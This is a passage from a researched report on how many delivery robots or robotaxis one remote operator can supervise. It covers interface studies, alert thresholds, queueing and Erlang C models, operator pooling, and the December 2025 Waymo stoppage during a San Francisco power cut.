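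Most importantly, the experiments measured the wrong outcome for robots on a pavement. When the task is finding victims or inspecting buildings, success depends on the whole team's results, so neglecting one robot matters little if the others do well. On a pavement, an operator who neglects one robot may miss that it has knocked someone over.

A company with a fleet could run the missing experiment itself by giving the same trained operators three, five and ten robots on comparable shifts. It could stage harmless faults that the robots do not report, such as a camera that slowly loses its view, and measure how long each operator takes to notice. This would reveal a loss of awareness that the company could easily miss if it only counted completed deliveries.

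## Can better interfaces and alerts let one person handle more robots?

A better interface can shorten each intervention, and good alerts can direct the operator to the robot that most needs help. In simulations, both have improved people's performance when supervising several machines at once. On a street, the benefit also depends on whether the operator can safely look away after giving a command and whether the robots can detect when they need help.

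### How much time a command saves

Suppose roadworks force a robot to make a 40-metre detour at 3 km/h, which takes 48 seconds. An operator who spends 13 seconds understanding the scene and then steers the whole way is busy for 61 seconds. With tele-assistance, the operator might take 17 seconds to understand the scene and choose a route, and the robot then drives itself.

If the operator then turns to another robot, the service time is 17 seconds. In the earlier example of ten robots that each request help every 20 minutes, this would cut the mean wait from about 40 seconds to about two seconds. But if the operator watches until the robot has passed the roadworks, the service time is 65 seconds, slightly longer than with tele-driving.

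The 13 and 17 seconds come from a laboratory experiment by Nick, Lamesic and Deml, in *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*. They showed 35 people, mostly students, recordings of traffic situations in which an automated car needed help. Participants either chose a software-generated plan or drew a path. The faster method, apparently choosing a plan, took 17 seconds on average, and the other took 20. With both methods, about three-quarters of the time passed before the participant's first input. This fits Olsen and Wood's experience that giving the command is a minor part of an intervention. Making the scene easier to understand may therefore save more time than removing a few clicks.

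In a related experiment, *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml had 18 people classify an obstacle, draw a path or tap waypoints. These took 28, 34 and 36 seconds on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. The times run only until the participant submitted the instruction, so they leave out any watching afterwards.

Few studies directly compare giving a robot commands with tele-driving it. The review *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) lists only one that compared drawing a path with driving directly. In that simulation, drawing was slower but worked better with latency and on slippery roads. The claim that commands save time is therefore based more on reasoning than on measurement.

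Companies have other reasons to prefer commands. Motional, a robotaxi developer, argues that steering its cars remotely would require zero latency and a constantly good connection, both of which are impossible. Its staff instead send high-level commands or draw a path. However, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* that such systems are hard to build and maintain because they are deeply integrated with the automated driving software.

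### What experienced operators thought of a command menu

Tener and Lanir designed a tablet interface for operators who help robotaxis and automated shuttles in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025). They based it on commands that 17 experienced operators suggested in Tener and Lanir's earlier study, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024).

When a vehicle stops, the tablet shows it from behind, with a red circle around whatever is blocking the way. A menu offers commands that suit the problem, such as "Bypass from Left" for a fallen branch. Some commands open a short dialogue. After choosing "Reroute", for example, the operator can ask for an alternative route, then confirm or cancel it. The operator can also plot a route on a map, or tell the vehicle that an object is harmless. A status bar shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote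 driver is in control. The same desk has a steering wheel and pedals for tele-driving.

The menu works only if software has correctly identified why the vehicle stopped. Otherwise the operator has to work out the problem and search through the full list of commands.

Tener and Lanir tested the design with 14 people. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop systems for doing so. In online sessions of about 90 minutes, they clicked through a 175-screen prototype. The prototype covered three situations: police blocking the road, joining heavy traffic, and an obstacle in the way.

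All but one participant thought commands were a realistic and desirable way to control a vehicle. Participants rated overall usability at 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost exactly the average from 21 studies of other systems. They were less happy with the information on the screen, which scored 3.5 against an average of 3.0.

Their criticisms were more revealing than the scores. Four participants wanted the steering wheel and pedals for the busy junction. One of them said an operator must be able to change course at once if a motorcycle appears. Several did not know whether "Progress Slowly" meant the vehicle would move a fixed distance or keep creeping forward. Others asked for a rear view or cameras they could move. Three worried that operators would become careless because the view resembled a driving game.

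Three participants also said they focused so closely on the video that an operator could miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Tener and Lanir therefore suggest overlaying important information on the video. Placement matters even more for an operator with ten robots, because a warning about one may appear while the operator is concentrating on another.

One participant doubted that real sensors could produce the view from behind, because they have a limited range and objects block them. Yet when this participant's company built something similar, its users stopped looking at the cameras. This could create a new risk, because an operator who relies on the view will not see anything the sensors fail to detect.

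Another participant estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the other three would still need tele-driving. Suppose the seven resemble the roadworks example and the three difficult cases take three minutes each. Tele-driving in all ten cases would occupy the operator for about 16 minutes. Using commands for the seven easier ones would reduce this to 11 minutes, even if the operator never watched the vehicle afterwards. Each easier case would take less than a third as long as with tele-driving, but the total would fall by only about a third because the difficult cases would still take nine minutes.

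The prototype could not show whether commands save time, because it consisted of prepared pictures and participants helped one vehicle at a time. Tener and Lanir acknowledge that the saving is unproven, since the operator may have to watch the vehicle until it has carried out each command. They plan to compare commands with tele-driving in a later study.

The same research group has begun similar work on delivery robots. Lanir's *Teleoperation Interfaces for Last-Mile Delivery Robots* reports that workshop participants identified 35 operator tasks and 76 commands across 12 situations, then sorted the commands into groups. They agreed only moderately on which commands were essential and how to group them. A menu of 76 commands would take time to search, so the software would have to show the few that fit the situation. The group has designed a prototype but has not reported how quickly operators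 work with it or how many robots each can handle.

A good interface may also let people work for longer. A software executive interviewed for *Navigating the Last Mile* said that a good driver could work for 12 hours with a good interface, but would be exhausted after four with badly placed buttons and high latency. The executive's company sells remote-operation software, and no measurements support the figures.

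### How software can choose the next robot

An operator with several robots has to decide which one to help before giving any command. Software can make or support this decision in four steps:

1. It estimates how likely each robot is to need help, using signs such as a blocked path, an unusual tilt or a long stop.
2. It ranks the robots by the harm that a delay could cause.
3. It alerts the operator to the robot at the top of the list.
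4. It opens that robot's cameras and shows where the robot is, why it stopped and what it was trying to do.

The robot most likely to need help is not always the most urgent. Suppose one robot definitely has a jammed lid, while another has paused on a crossing and has a 20% chance of being stuck. If each minute of delay is 50 times as harmful for a robot stuck on the crossing, the expected harm per minute is 0.2 × 50 = 10 times as high there, so the operator should check that robot first.

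Engineers can set such priorities by hand, or software can learn them from an operator. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) took the second approach in *Scaled Autonomy*. They proposed recording an operator's choices with a few robots, when the operator can follow them all, and using those choices as a guide when there are too many to follow.

The software gives each robot a score, $\phi(s_i)$, based on its current state $s_i$. The model assumes that, with $n$ robots, the operator chooses robot $i$ with probability

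$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\phi(s_j)}}$$

For example, if one robot scores 2 and three others score 0, the operator would choose that robot 71% of the time. During training, the software adjusts the scores until they best fit the operator's actual choices. It can then score any number of robots and switch the operator to the one with the highest score.

The model compares robots with one another because an operator may ignore a robot in trouble when another is in worse trouble. A simpler method treats every unchosen robot as not needing help, so it would mislabel the ignored robot. In a test with 12 simulated robots and a simulated operator, the comparison model picked the right robot 79% of the time, while the simpler method did so 32% of the time.

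Twelve people then guided robots through a video game with hazards and health packs. Each person first managed four robots to train the software, then managed 12 with and without its help. The robots performed significantly better as a team when the software chose which robot the person controlled. People also found the task easier with help, rating its ease 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9 without. They felt more successful too, but this difference was no longer significant after they saw their scores.

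In a pilot test, the software only highlighted the recommended robot and left the others on screen. This tended to confuse people, who preferred to be switched to the recommended robot automatically. On a street, an automatic switch could take an operator away from a robot halfway through a manoeuvre, so the software would need to detect when the operator can safely leave.

Swamy and colleagues also tried the method with real robots, but only three small ones, which one of the researchers drove around buckets in a laboratory. The software always had each robot's position, whereas a delivery robot may not detect that someone has covered its camera. If an operator neglects quiet robots, software that learns from that operator will do the same.

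Later research has used operators' help to improve the robots themselves. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), by Hoque and colleagues, studied fleets in which robots call remote supervisors and learn from their corrections. Software assigns supervisors based on signs such as how uncertain a robot is, how unfamiliar its situation is or how risky it seems. The researchers judged such methods by "return on human effort", the fleet's average performance divided by the amount of human help. They tested them on 100 simulated robots and on four real robot arms that two people supervised over the internet.

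Supervisors can solve the same problem in different ways. If one passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, a robot that averages their steering could drive straight into it. *IIFL* (2023) therefore extends the approach to supervisors who act differently from one another. It also gives a tipped-over delivery robot as an example of a failure that needs a physical reset. This line of research could eventually reduce how often robots need help, but its physical test had only two robots per supervisor. Return on human effort also doesn't measure safety unless the company counts accidents as part of performance.

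### Watching every robot or answering only when called

In the earlier example, watching ten robots takes 83% of an operator's time. Waiting for robots to call instead, as at Baemin, frees all that time, but a robot that gets into trouble and doesn't call may go unnoticed.

Each robot's software needs a setting for how likely trouble must be before it calls the operator. A more cautious setting misses fewer real problems but produces more false alarms. Suppose ten robots each check once a minute, for ten hours, whether they need help, and a robot really is in trouble in 20 of those 6,000 checks. The table shows three possible settings, with invented detection rates.

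| Setting | Real problems reported | Real problems missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call only when fairly sure | 14 | 6 | 6 | 70% |
| Middle setting | 18 | 2 | 60 | 23% |
| Call at the slightest doubt | 19 | 1 | 299 | 6% |

If the operator takes 15 seconds to dismiss a false alarm, false alarms at the most cautious setting would take up 75 minutes over the ten hours, still much less than the 500 minutes needed to watch every robot. The greater danger is that the operator stops taking alerts seriously when only one in 17 is real. With 20 robots, false alarms would arrive about once a minute. An operator who wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real alerts would deal with about 15 problems, fewer than the 18 reported at the middle setting.

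The setting should also depend on where the robot is. If a missed problem costs $C_m$ and a false alarm costs $C_f$, the robot should call when its estimated chance of being in trouble is higher than

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If missing a problem when the robot is in a road is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should alert the operator whenever the chance of a problem is above 1%. Outside a restaurant, where missing a problem might be only four times as bad as a false alarm, it can wait until the chance is above 20%.

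Adjusting the setting does not help when a robot's sensors do not register the problem, such as a light collision. Separate software in the control room can catch some of these cases by flagging any robot that has stopped moving or sending data for no known reason. The operator could also check a different robot for five seconds each minute, which would take about 8% of their time and cover a fleet of ten every ten minutes. These checks would find a robot stuck behind a bin after five minutes on average, but would almost certainly miss a brief collision.

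### What draws an operator's attention

Operators may not naturally look at the robot that needs attention. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 12 novices watched eight minutes of recordings of two robots in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Relative to how often each activity occurred, they looked over at the other robot more when it was handling objects and less when it was driving or standing still. One participant became bored when a robot got stuck and only paid attention again when it seemed to find something new.

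Delivery robots spend nearly all their time driving or standing still, and a robot that has silently got stuck may be the least interesting picture on the screen. The result is only suggestive, because the robots worked indoors and the researchers asked participants to talk to them, which may have changed where participants looked. The study also did not test alerts.

Participants also lost focus when they could not tell what a robot was trying to do. A short label such as "waiting for a gap in traffic" could help an operator distinguish a normal stop from a problem. Individual habits varied, but people who watched the same scene tended to look at similar actions.

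### AI that suggests what the operator wants to do

AI models that process pictures and text could shorten the slowest part of an intervention. Instead of examining four camera views, the operator might read "Van blocking pavement, clear path on the left, child near the van" and approve a suggested route. No published trial appears to have tested this with one person supervising several delivery robots. The assistant that selects commands in *Guiding, not Driving* had not been built, and a person will play its part in the planned follow-up.

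The closest trial involved a single robot that moved around and handled objects. *Casper* (2025) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to infer what an operator wants the robot to do, so the operator does not have to control every movement. In a study with 13 people, it reduced workload and increased satisfaction compared with full manual control and earlier assistance methods. People also completed more tasks with it, but did not rate their own performance significantly higher. The researchers suggest that the system's occasional wrong guesses made people feel less successful.

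Checking an AI model's suggestions can be tiring. Zhou and colleagues had language models suggest why a participant had looked from one camera to another, and asked participants to correct the suggestions. One participant said this took less time but felt like more mental effort, and that the suggestions would have to be right 80 to 90% of the time to be worth using. That accuracy would be far too low for supervising robots on a street. If a summary left out a child near a van one time in ten, the operator would still have to check the cameras every time, which would take up most of the time saved.

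### Gains with one machine and with several

Only some of these aids have results from people who were responsible for several machines at once.

| Aid | Machines or requests at once | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested route instead of drawing one (Colley and colleagues) | Up to four requests from simulated cars | Lower workload and fewer missed requests |
| Software that chooses which robot to control (Swamy and colleagues) | 12 simulated robots, or 3 small real ones | Better team performance |
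| Choosing a plan instead of drawing a path (Nick and colleagues) | One | Apparently about three seconds faster |
| Command menu (Tener and Lanir) | One | Mostly positive opinions, time saving not measured |
| AI that infers the operator's intention (*Casper*) | One | Lower workload and higher satisfaction |

Time saved on one machine helps an operator supervise a fleet only if the operator can spend it on another robot. Participants in the experiment by Colley and colleagues could do this because the simulated cars avoided collisions by themselves. A delivery robot that needs watching after every command would not free its operator in the same way.

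Even when an aid saves time, the company has to decide whether to use that time to shorten waits or to add robots. Suppose better commands halve the service time in the queueing example, from one minute to 30 seconds. With ten robots, the mean wait falls from 39 seconds to 8. If the company also doubles the number of robots to 20, the mean wait is 23 seconds, still shorter than before, and the operator is about as busy as with the original ten. But twice as many robots could then get into trouble without calling for help. *What Is Worse than a Back Seat Driver* (2026) urges designers, operators and regulators to question such scaling and to ask under what conditions remote operation is justified at all.

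## Do operators who share a fleet do better than operators working alone?

When two operators have ten robots each, a robot can wait for one of them while the other has nothing to do. In an operator pool, all the operators share one fleet, and whoever is free takes the next request. In theory, this shortens waits a great deal. In experiments, sharing made the work feel easier but did not clearly improve the results, partly because operators had to avoid getting in each other's way.

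### One request, two operators

In a shared control system, all the operators see the same map and list of robots, with each robot's status and the name of anyone handling it. Requests for help go into a single queue. An interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile* described an "administrator" screen on which one person assigns each call to an operator. Software can also assign calls, taking into account the robot and the available operators.

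Once an operator has accepted a request, a lock prevents anyone else from commanding that robot. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) describes an interface through which two people shared nine simulated robots that moved objects. If both sent the same robot somewhere, it obeyed the later command. In traffic, this could be dangerous, because a second operator might send a robot forward just after the first had told it to wait. To avoid such conflicts over an object, an operator in the study could claim it by clicking a lock icon, which turned red on the other person's screen, and the other person could not override the claim.

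Suppose a robot stops at 18:02 because a removal van is blocking the pavement. The software assigns its request for help to Ana, who is free, and locks the robot to her desk. She asks the movers through the loudspeaker how long they need, and they say five minutes. She puts the request on hold with a note: "Van leaving about 18:07. Gap on left too narrow."

At 18:06, another robot stops on a crossing, and Ana turns to it. The van leaves while she is still busy, so the software offers the first robot to her colleague Ben. The lock passes to him only when he accepts, so one person is responsible for the robot throughout. Ben reads the note, checks that the pavement is clear and presses "go". He closes the request once the robot is moving. Without the note, he might have tried the narrow gap or questioned the movers again.

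If the van had stayed and the only way past it led into the road, Ben could have passed the request to a shift manager, who might approve a detour, cancel the delivery or send a field team. The system also needs a rule for failures. If Ana's computer crashes, her lock should expire, the request should return to the queue, and the robot should reject any late command from her desk.

### How much pooling shortens the wait

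The one-operator queueing model needs only a small change to cover a pair. When two or more robots need help, the pair completes interventions twice as fast as one person would. With $N$ robots, the likelihood that exactly $k$ of them need help, relative to the likelihood that none do, is

$$\frac{N!}{(N-k)!} \cdot \frac{(\lambda/\mu)^k}{2^{k-1}} \qquad \text{for } k \geq 1$$

As before, each robot requests help every 20 minutes on average and an intervention lasts one minute. For 20 robots, the terms from $k=0$ onwards are 1, 1, 0.475, 0.214, 0.091 and smaller ones, which add up to 2.837. Both operators are therefore free 35% of the time, one is busy another 35%, and both are busy the remaining 29%. On average, 0.9424 operators are busy, so the pair completes 0.9424 interventions a minute. The mean wait is

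$$W = \frac{20}{0.9424} - 20 - 1 = 0.22 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 13 seconds. With ten robots each, it was 39 seconds. The table compares several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Each operator busy | Mean wait | Chance of any wait | Chance of waiting over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators with 10 robots each | 46% | 39 seconds | 42% | 5.9% |
| Two operators sharing 20 robots | 47% | 13 seconds | 27% | 0.7% |
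| Two operators sharing 29 robots | 67% | 37 seconds | 51% | 4.0% |
| Five operators sharing 50 robots | 48% | 2 seconds | 9% | less than 0.01% |

The pair could supervise 29 robots instead of 20, or 14.5 per operator, with the same mean wait as before. A thirtieth robot would raise the wait to just over 40 seconds. But with 29 robots, the operators would be busy two-thirds of the time instead of less than half, so they would have less time to notice problems that robots do not report.

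Sharing a fleet reduces long waits more than short ones. The share of requests that wait more than 30 seconds halves, from 30% to 15%, while the share that wait more than three minutes falls to about a ninth of its previous level. One long intervention can hold up every robot that depends on a single operator, but robots shared by a pair are held up only when both operators are busy. If a company allows no more than 1% of requests to wait over three minutes, two operators working separately can supervise four robots each, eight in total, while a pair sharing a fleet can supervise 21.

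Waits also grow less in a larger pool when one operator takes a break. If one of the two operators leaves, the other has 20 robots and the mean wait rises from 13 seconds to 167. If one of five leaves, the mean wait rises from two seconds to eight.

Sharing a fleet does little for operators who already have too much to do, because it adds no working time. If each intervention takes three minutes and two operators supervise ten robots each, a robot waits 9.1 minutes on average. Sharing the 20 robots reduces this only to 7.8 minutes. The model also assumes that the operators are equally fast and that sharing never slows them down.

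### Shared pools against assigned robots

Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested pooling with 24 pairs of people, each pair supervising 24 simulated search robots. Half the pairs shared all 24 robots, while in the other half each person had 12. The robots explored a damaged building by themselves while participants watched the camera feeds, drove robots when necessary and marked victims on a map. Each pair worked for three 25-minute sessions. When pairs shared the robots, a label above each camera feed showed when a partner was driving that robot.

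The two arrangements did not differ significantly in victims found, victims missed or marking errors, but people who shared robots reported a lower workload, especially less effort and frustration. The difference was clearest for whichever member of the pair reported the higher workload. Members of a sharing pair also differed more in how many victims each found. These results suggest that the faster person took over some of the slower one's work.

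There are several possible reasons why sharing did not improve the results. The queueing model assumes that robots report their own problems, but the search robots did not call for help when a victim appeared. People had to notice victims themselves, and sharing doubled the number of cameras each person could watch. *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, points out that the building contained a fixed number of victims, which limited how far a faster team could pull ahead. People with their own robots also spent more time driving them, which may have made up for the lack of help from a partner.

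Experiments by the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon group were similarly inconclusive. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009), pairs of operators either divided 24 robots between them or shared them in a "call center". Pairs that divided the robots searched a slightly larger area but found no more victims. *Teams for Teams* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2010) reports "equivocal" results from a later comparison that also varied whether people or software planned the robots' routes.

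In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien looked more closely at the 30 pairs in that study who shared their robots. Nobody told them how to divide the work. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups and seven used a mixture. Joint pairs found more victims than pairs who split the robots, and marked them more accurately. But they missed more of the victims who appeared on their cameras.

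This is weak evidence for joint control because the pairs chose their own methods. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had software that planned the robots' routes, compared with three of the 12 pairs who split the robots between them. That software alone raised the average number of victims found from 12.3 to 15.9. Even when the analysis allowed for route planning, the number of victims found per area searched depended on how the pairs organized themselves. Wang and colleagues expected a stronger benefit from pooling if robots could report when they needed help, as delivery robots often can.

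Gao and colleagues also built a computer model of their experiment to find out when sharing helps most. They made one of two simulated operators up to six times slower. With assigned robots, the slow operator was eventually busy about three times as long as the other. With shared robots, the slow operator was busy only about one and a half times as long, and the number of missed victims rose more slowly. Sharing helped little when work arrived evenly. It should therefore help a delivery company most when demand is uneven, for example when restaurants are busy in one district and quiet in another.

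### Hierarchies and flat teams

*Navigating the Last Mile* describes a hierarchy of observers, operators and shift managers, which divides people by task instead of by robot. In a flat team, everyone does every job.

In a hierarchy, people can concentrate on one task and may follow procedures more consistently, and a manager can check risky decisions. But an incident may have to pass through several people before anyone acts. A flat team can respond faster and costs less for a small fleet, but its members have to keep track of more at once and may tire when many requests arrive. The Haifa researchers think a hierarchy suits larger fleets, although they say their interviews cannot show which structure works better. Some companies may use both, depending on the time of day or the type of robot.

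Dividing the work by task can also leave it unbalanced. In the earlier example, checking ten robots takes 83% of one person's time, and interventions take 46%. If one person only checks and another only intervenes, the first is overloaded while the second is idle more than half the time. If both people do both jobs, each is busy about 65% of the time. But whenever one is helping a robot, the other has to do all the checks, or some will be late.

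*Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2015) compared teams of specialists with teams of all-rounders. Ten teams of three handled emergencies on a map, and each person controlled three simulated vehicles. Teams had to send a scout to identify each new contact, then a rescue or tactical vehicle to deal with it. Each specialist controlled all of the team's vehicles of one type, while each all-rounder controlled one of every type.

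Specialist teams completed tasks faster overall, but all-round teams coped better when tasks arrived in bursts. The size of both effects is uncertain because the published test statistics do not match the stated significance levels, probably through misprints.

The all-round teams lost time mainly through poor coordination. They sent two vehicles to the same contact about 17 times per mission, compared with ten times in specialist teams. At one point, an operator tried to help with four contacts that teammates had already claimed. All three of that operator's vehicles stood idle while another contact had nobody assigned to it. A central request queue would prevent much of this by assigning each task to one person.

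### Seeing what a colleague is doing

In a second experiment with 24 all-round teams of three, Gao and colleagues tested two aids that showed people which tasks their teammates had already claimed. One shrank claimed contacts and turned them white on the map, and the other listed the unclaimed contacts separately. With both aids, the average time to complete a task fell from 292 to 242 seconds, chat messages fell from about 14 to five per mission, and workload fell slightly. The map icons greatly reduced conflicts over tasks, but the list alone made little difference. A delivery fleet's screen should therefore mark claimed robots on the map, where operators are already looking.

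*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on shared displays. Eight pairs took part in a simulated emergency at a nuclear power plant. In each pair, one person flew a drone with a radiation sensor and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. They had to find a radiation source, shut it off and bring a rescue dummy to safety. Each pair worked in three conditions: side by side with a shared interface, apart with the shared interface, and side by side with individual interfaces.

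| | Together, shared interface | Apart, shared interface | Together, individual interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time | 292.8 seconds | 351.6 seconds | 385.1 seconds |
| Collisions per mission | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay at handoffs | 6.6 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 17.3 seconds |
| Situation awareness answers correct | 91% | 80% | 69% |
| Workload score | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |

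Pairs were fastest and had the fewest collisions when they sat together and shared an interface. Separating them raised their workload sharply and lowered their trust. Giving them individual interfaces while they sat together did not significantly change workload or trust, but it made them slower and less aware of what their partner was doing.

Some of the improvement may have come from extra camera views rather than from sharing a screen. The shared interface also showed views from three fixed cameras around the plant, while people with individual interfaces saw only their own robot's camera.

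Each person in the experiment controlled only one robot, so the results do not show that working in pairs lets operators supervise more robots. The drone and ground robot also had to work together throughout the mission, whereas delivery robots usually work independently. Operators in different cities may therefore lose less from being apart than these pairs did, especially if they need to coordinate only at handover. Still, if a company spreads its operators across time zones, a shared screen probably won't replace everything they would gain from sitting together.

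People also seem to prefer having both speech and on-screen signals. Patel and colleagues had seven pairs share nine robots under four conditions: no communication, a voice call, on-screen information about each other's actions, or both. Participants rated the combination best overall, followed by the voice call. They found speech better for conveying a partner's intentions and the screen better for showing what the robots were doing. Task scores did not differ significantly, perhaps because the pairs improved with practice and often finished early.

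### What sharing costs

Sharing a fleet creates new problems. *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, 2020) lists unbalanced workload, uneven awareness and conflict between operators. In the 24-robot experiment, two people sometimes tried to drive the same robot, even though a label showed which ones their partner was driving, and they had to talk to resolve it. Two people could also mark the same victim. In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who shared robots later deleted nearly half their marks, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots. In a delivery fleet, the equivalent of a duplicate mark would be two operators each sending a technician to the same robot.

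Talking also takes time. In a 25-minute session of the experiment by Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, pairs talked for an average of 178 seconds (about 12% of the session) when they shared robots and 53 seconds (about 4%) when they did not. But among the pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors, perhaps because they corrected each other. A company should therefore try to eliminate questions such as "Who has robot 14?" without discouraging operators from warning each other about mistakes.

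Responsibility can become unclear when a robot has not sent a request for help. Two operators may both see it leaning against a wall, and each may assume the other is dealing with it. A second operator can catch something the first missed, but only if they both keep looking. A request queue can pass an unanswered call to someone else after a few seconds, but it cannot do this for a problem that no robot has reported, so someone still has to be responsible for watching each robot.

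Operators who share a fleet also know each robot and district less well, so they face unfamiliar scenes more often. An operator who works with the same ten robots every evening learns which kerbs cause trouble and which restaurants are slow to load, and handover notes cannot include everything that operator knows.

This loss could cancel much of the benefit of pooling. In the queueing example, when each operator supervises ten robots alone, a robot waits an average of 39 seconds for help and receives it for 60, so it stands still for 99 seconds per request. If sharing the 20 robots makes each intervention 12 seconds longer, the robot waits 24 seconds and receives help for 72, a total of 96. Help would come sooner, which matters if the robot is in a road, but the delivery would arrive hardly any earlier.

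A company can keep some of that familiarity by giving each operator a home group of robots. The operator watches that group and takes its requests, and a free colleague steps in when the operator is busy. Some of the pairs who shared robots in Gao and colleagues' study worked out a similar system themselves, dividing the robots by number or location but changing the plan when necessary.

In the queueing model, home groups keep the full benefit of pooling as long as no robot waits while any operator is free. In the 20-robot example, both operators are free for 37% of requests, and the robot's regular operator can take all of those. The regular operator also takes about half of the rest, so roughly two-thirds of requests would go to someone who knows the robot and the district. The mean wait would still be 13 seconds. However, while an operator is helping a colleague's robot, someone else has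 to watch that operator's own group.

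## What do accidents and mass stoppages show?

An operator pool works well when a few robots need help in the same minute, but it gives much less protection when a single event stops half the fleet, as happened to robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. Accidents involving delivery robots raise a different problem, because a robot that misreads a traffic light or a pedestrian may not request help.

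### Why requests arrive together

Many robots can get stuck for the same reason, because the robots in a fleet run much the same software and use the same maps, mobile networks and streets. This contradicts the queueing model's assumption.

The cause of a mass stoppage affects how requests for help reach the control room. After a power cut, every robot that comes to a dark traffic light may request help. A faulty software update can give the whole fleet the same problem overnight. A network outage blocks requests until the connection returns, and then they arrive in a burst. A blocked junction stops fewer robots but leaves them all in one place.

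Snow can also stop several robots at once. Global Estonian's *Maailma esimene pakirobotite ummik tuvastati Eestis* describes a video of a traffic jam of Starship robots in Tallinn, Estonia, after heavy snowfall. In another video, a police officer stopped traffic so that a stuck robot could cross the road.

### When half the fleet calls at once

Call centres use a formula called Erlang C to work out how many staff they need. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall applies it to remote operators. The chance that a request has to wait is

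$$P_C = \frac{\dfrac{A^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{A^i}{i!}+\dfrac{A^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-A}}$$

where $m$ is the number of operators on duty and $A$ is the average number of operators that the requests keep busy.

If 100 robots share five operators, a ratio of 20 robots to one operator, and each robot needs one minute of help per hour, then $A$ is 100 / 60, or about 1.7. Five operators are plenty on a normal day, because the formula gives a robot that needs help only a 3% chance of having to wait, and each operator is busy only a third of the time.

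Then it snows, and 50 robots request help within a minute or two. Each request now takes three minutes because an operator has to drive the robot out of the snow. The first five robots get help immediately, the next five wait three minutes, and the last five wait 27 minutes. The table compares this with two lower ratios.

| Teleoperation ratio | Operators on duty | Chance of any wait on a normal day | Mean wait in the snow | Longest wait in the snow |
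|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator to 5 robots | 20 | almost zero | 2.4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One operator to 10 robots | 10 | about 0.001% | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| One operator to 20 robots | 5 | 3% | 13.5 minutes | 27 minutes |

All three ratios look fine on a normal day, so months of good service would not show which would be adequate in the snow. Even at the lowest ratio, which needs four times as many operators as the highest, some robots wait six minutes.

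The table also assumes that each robot needs help only once. If robots get stuck again after ten minutes of driving, five operators cannot clear the queue. Each robot would wait about 17 minutes for every ten minutes it drove, until the snow melted or the company recalled the fleet. Erlang C cannot describe this, because it works only when $A$ is smaller than $m$.

Goodall's own, much larger example is an emergency in Boston in which the authorities stop automated driving, for example by closing roads on digital maps. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road there at any time. If every one needed a remote driver, the 19,072 operators he estimates for all driving in the United States could drive only about one in eight of them, and only if all the operators were at work at once. His estimate assumes that vehicles need help as rarely as Waymo's test cars did in California in 2018. At that rate,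 only about 2,400 operators would be helping a vehicle at any given moment, so the total presumably includes people on other shifts and extra staff for busy hours.

Although the scenario is hypothetical, it shows that a company can hire enough operators for ordinary requests at a reasonable cost, but not for the rare hour when every vehicle needs help. For that hour, it needs robots that can move out of the way by themselves, or a way to send one safe instruction to many robots at once.

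### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests and a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

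Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller power cuts. The checks overloaded the agents when a large power cut affected a large fleet.

In its account, Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but not how many got stuck. That number came out at a city hearing on 2 March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve the car. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

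Waymo's staffing that day is unknown. If it had about 70 agents on duty, as it did in February 2026, and all 1,500 cars had requested help at once, each agent would have had about 21 cars to help. At one minute per car, the last would have waited about 20 minutes. The real requests were spread over a longer period, but a car could send another request at the next dark junction, and the agents also had to help cars in other cities.

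Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure". This fits Waymo's explanation, since the cars stopped and sent requests for help, as their designers intended. Missy Cummings, who wrote the drone study with Mitchell, told Insurance Journal that the episode showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

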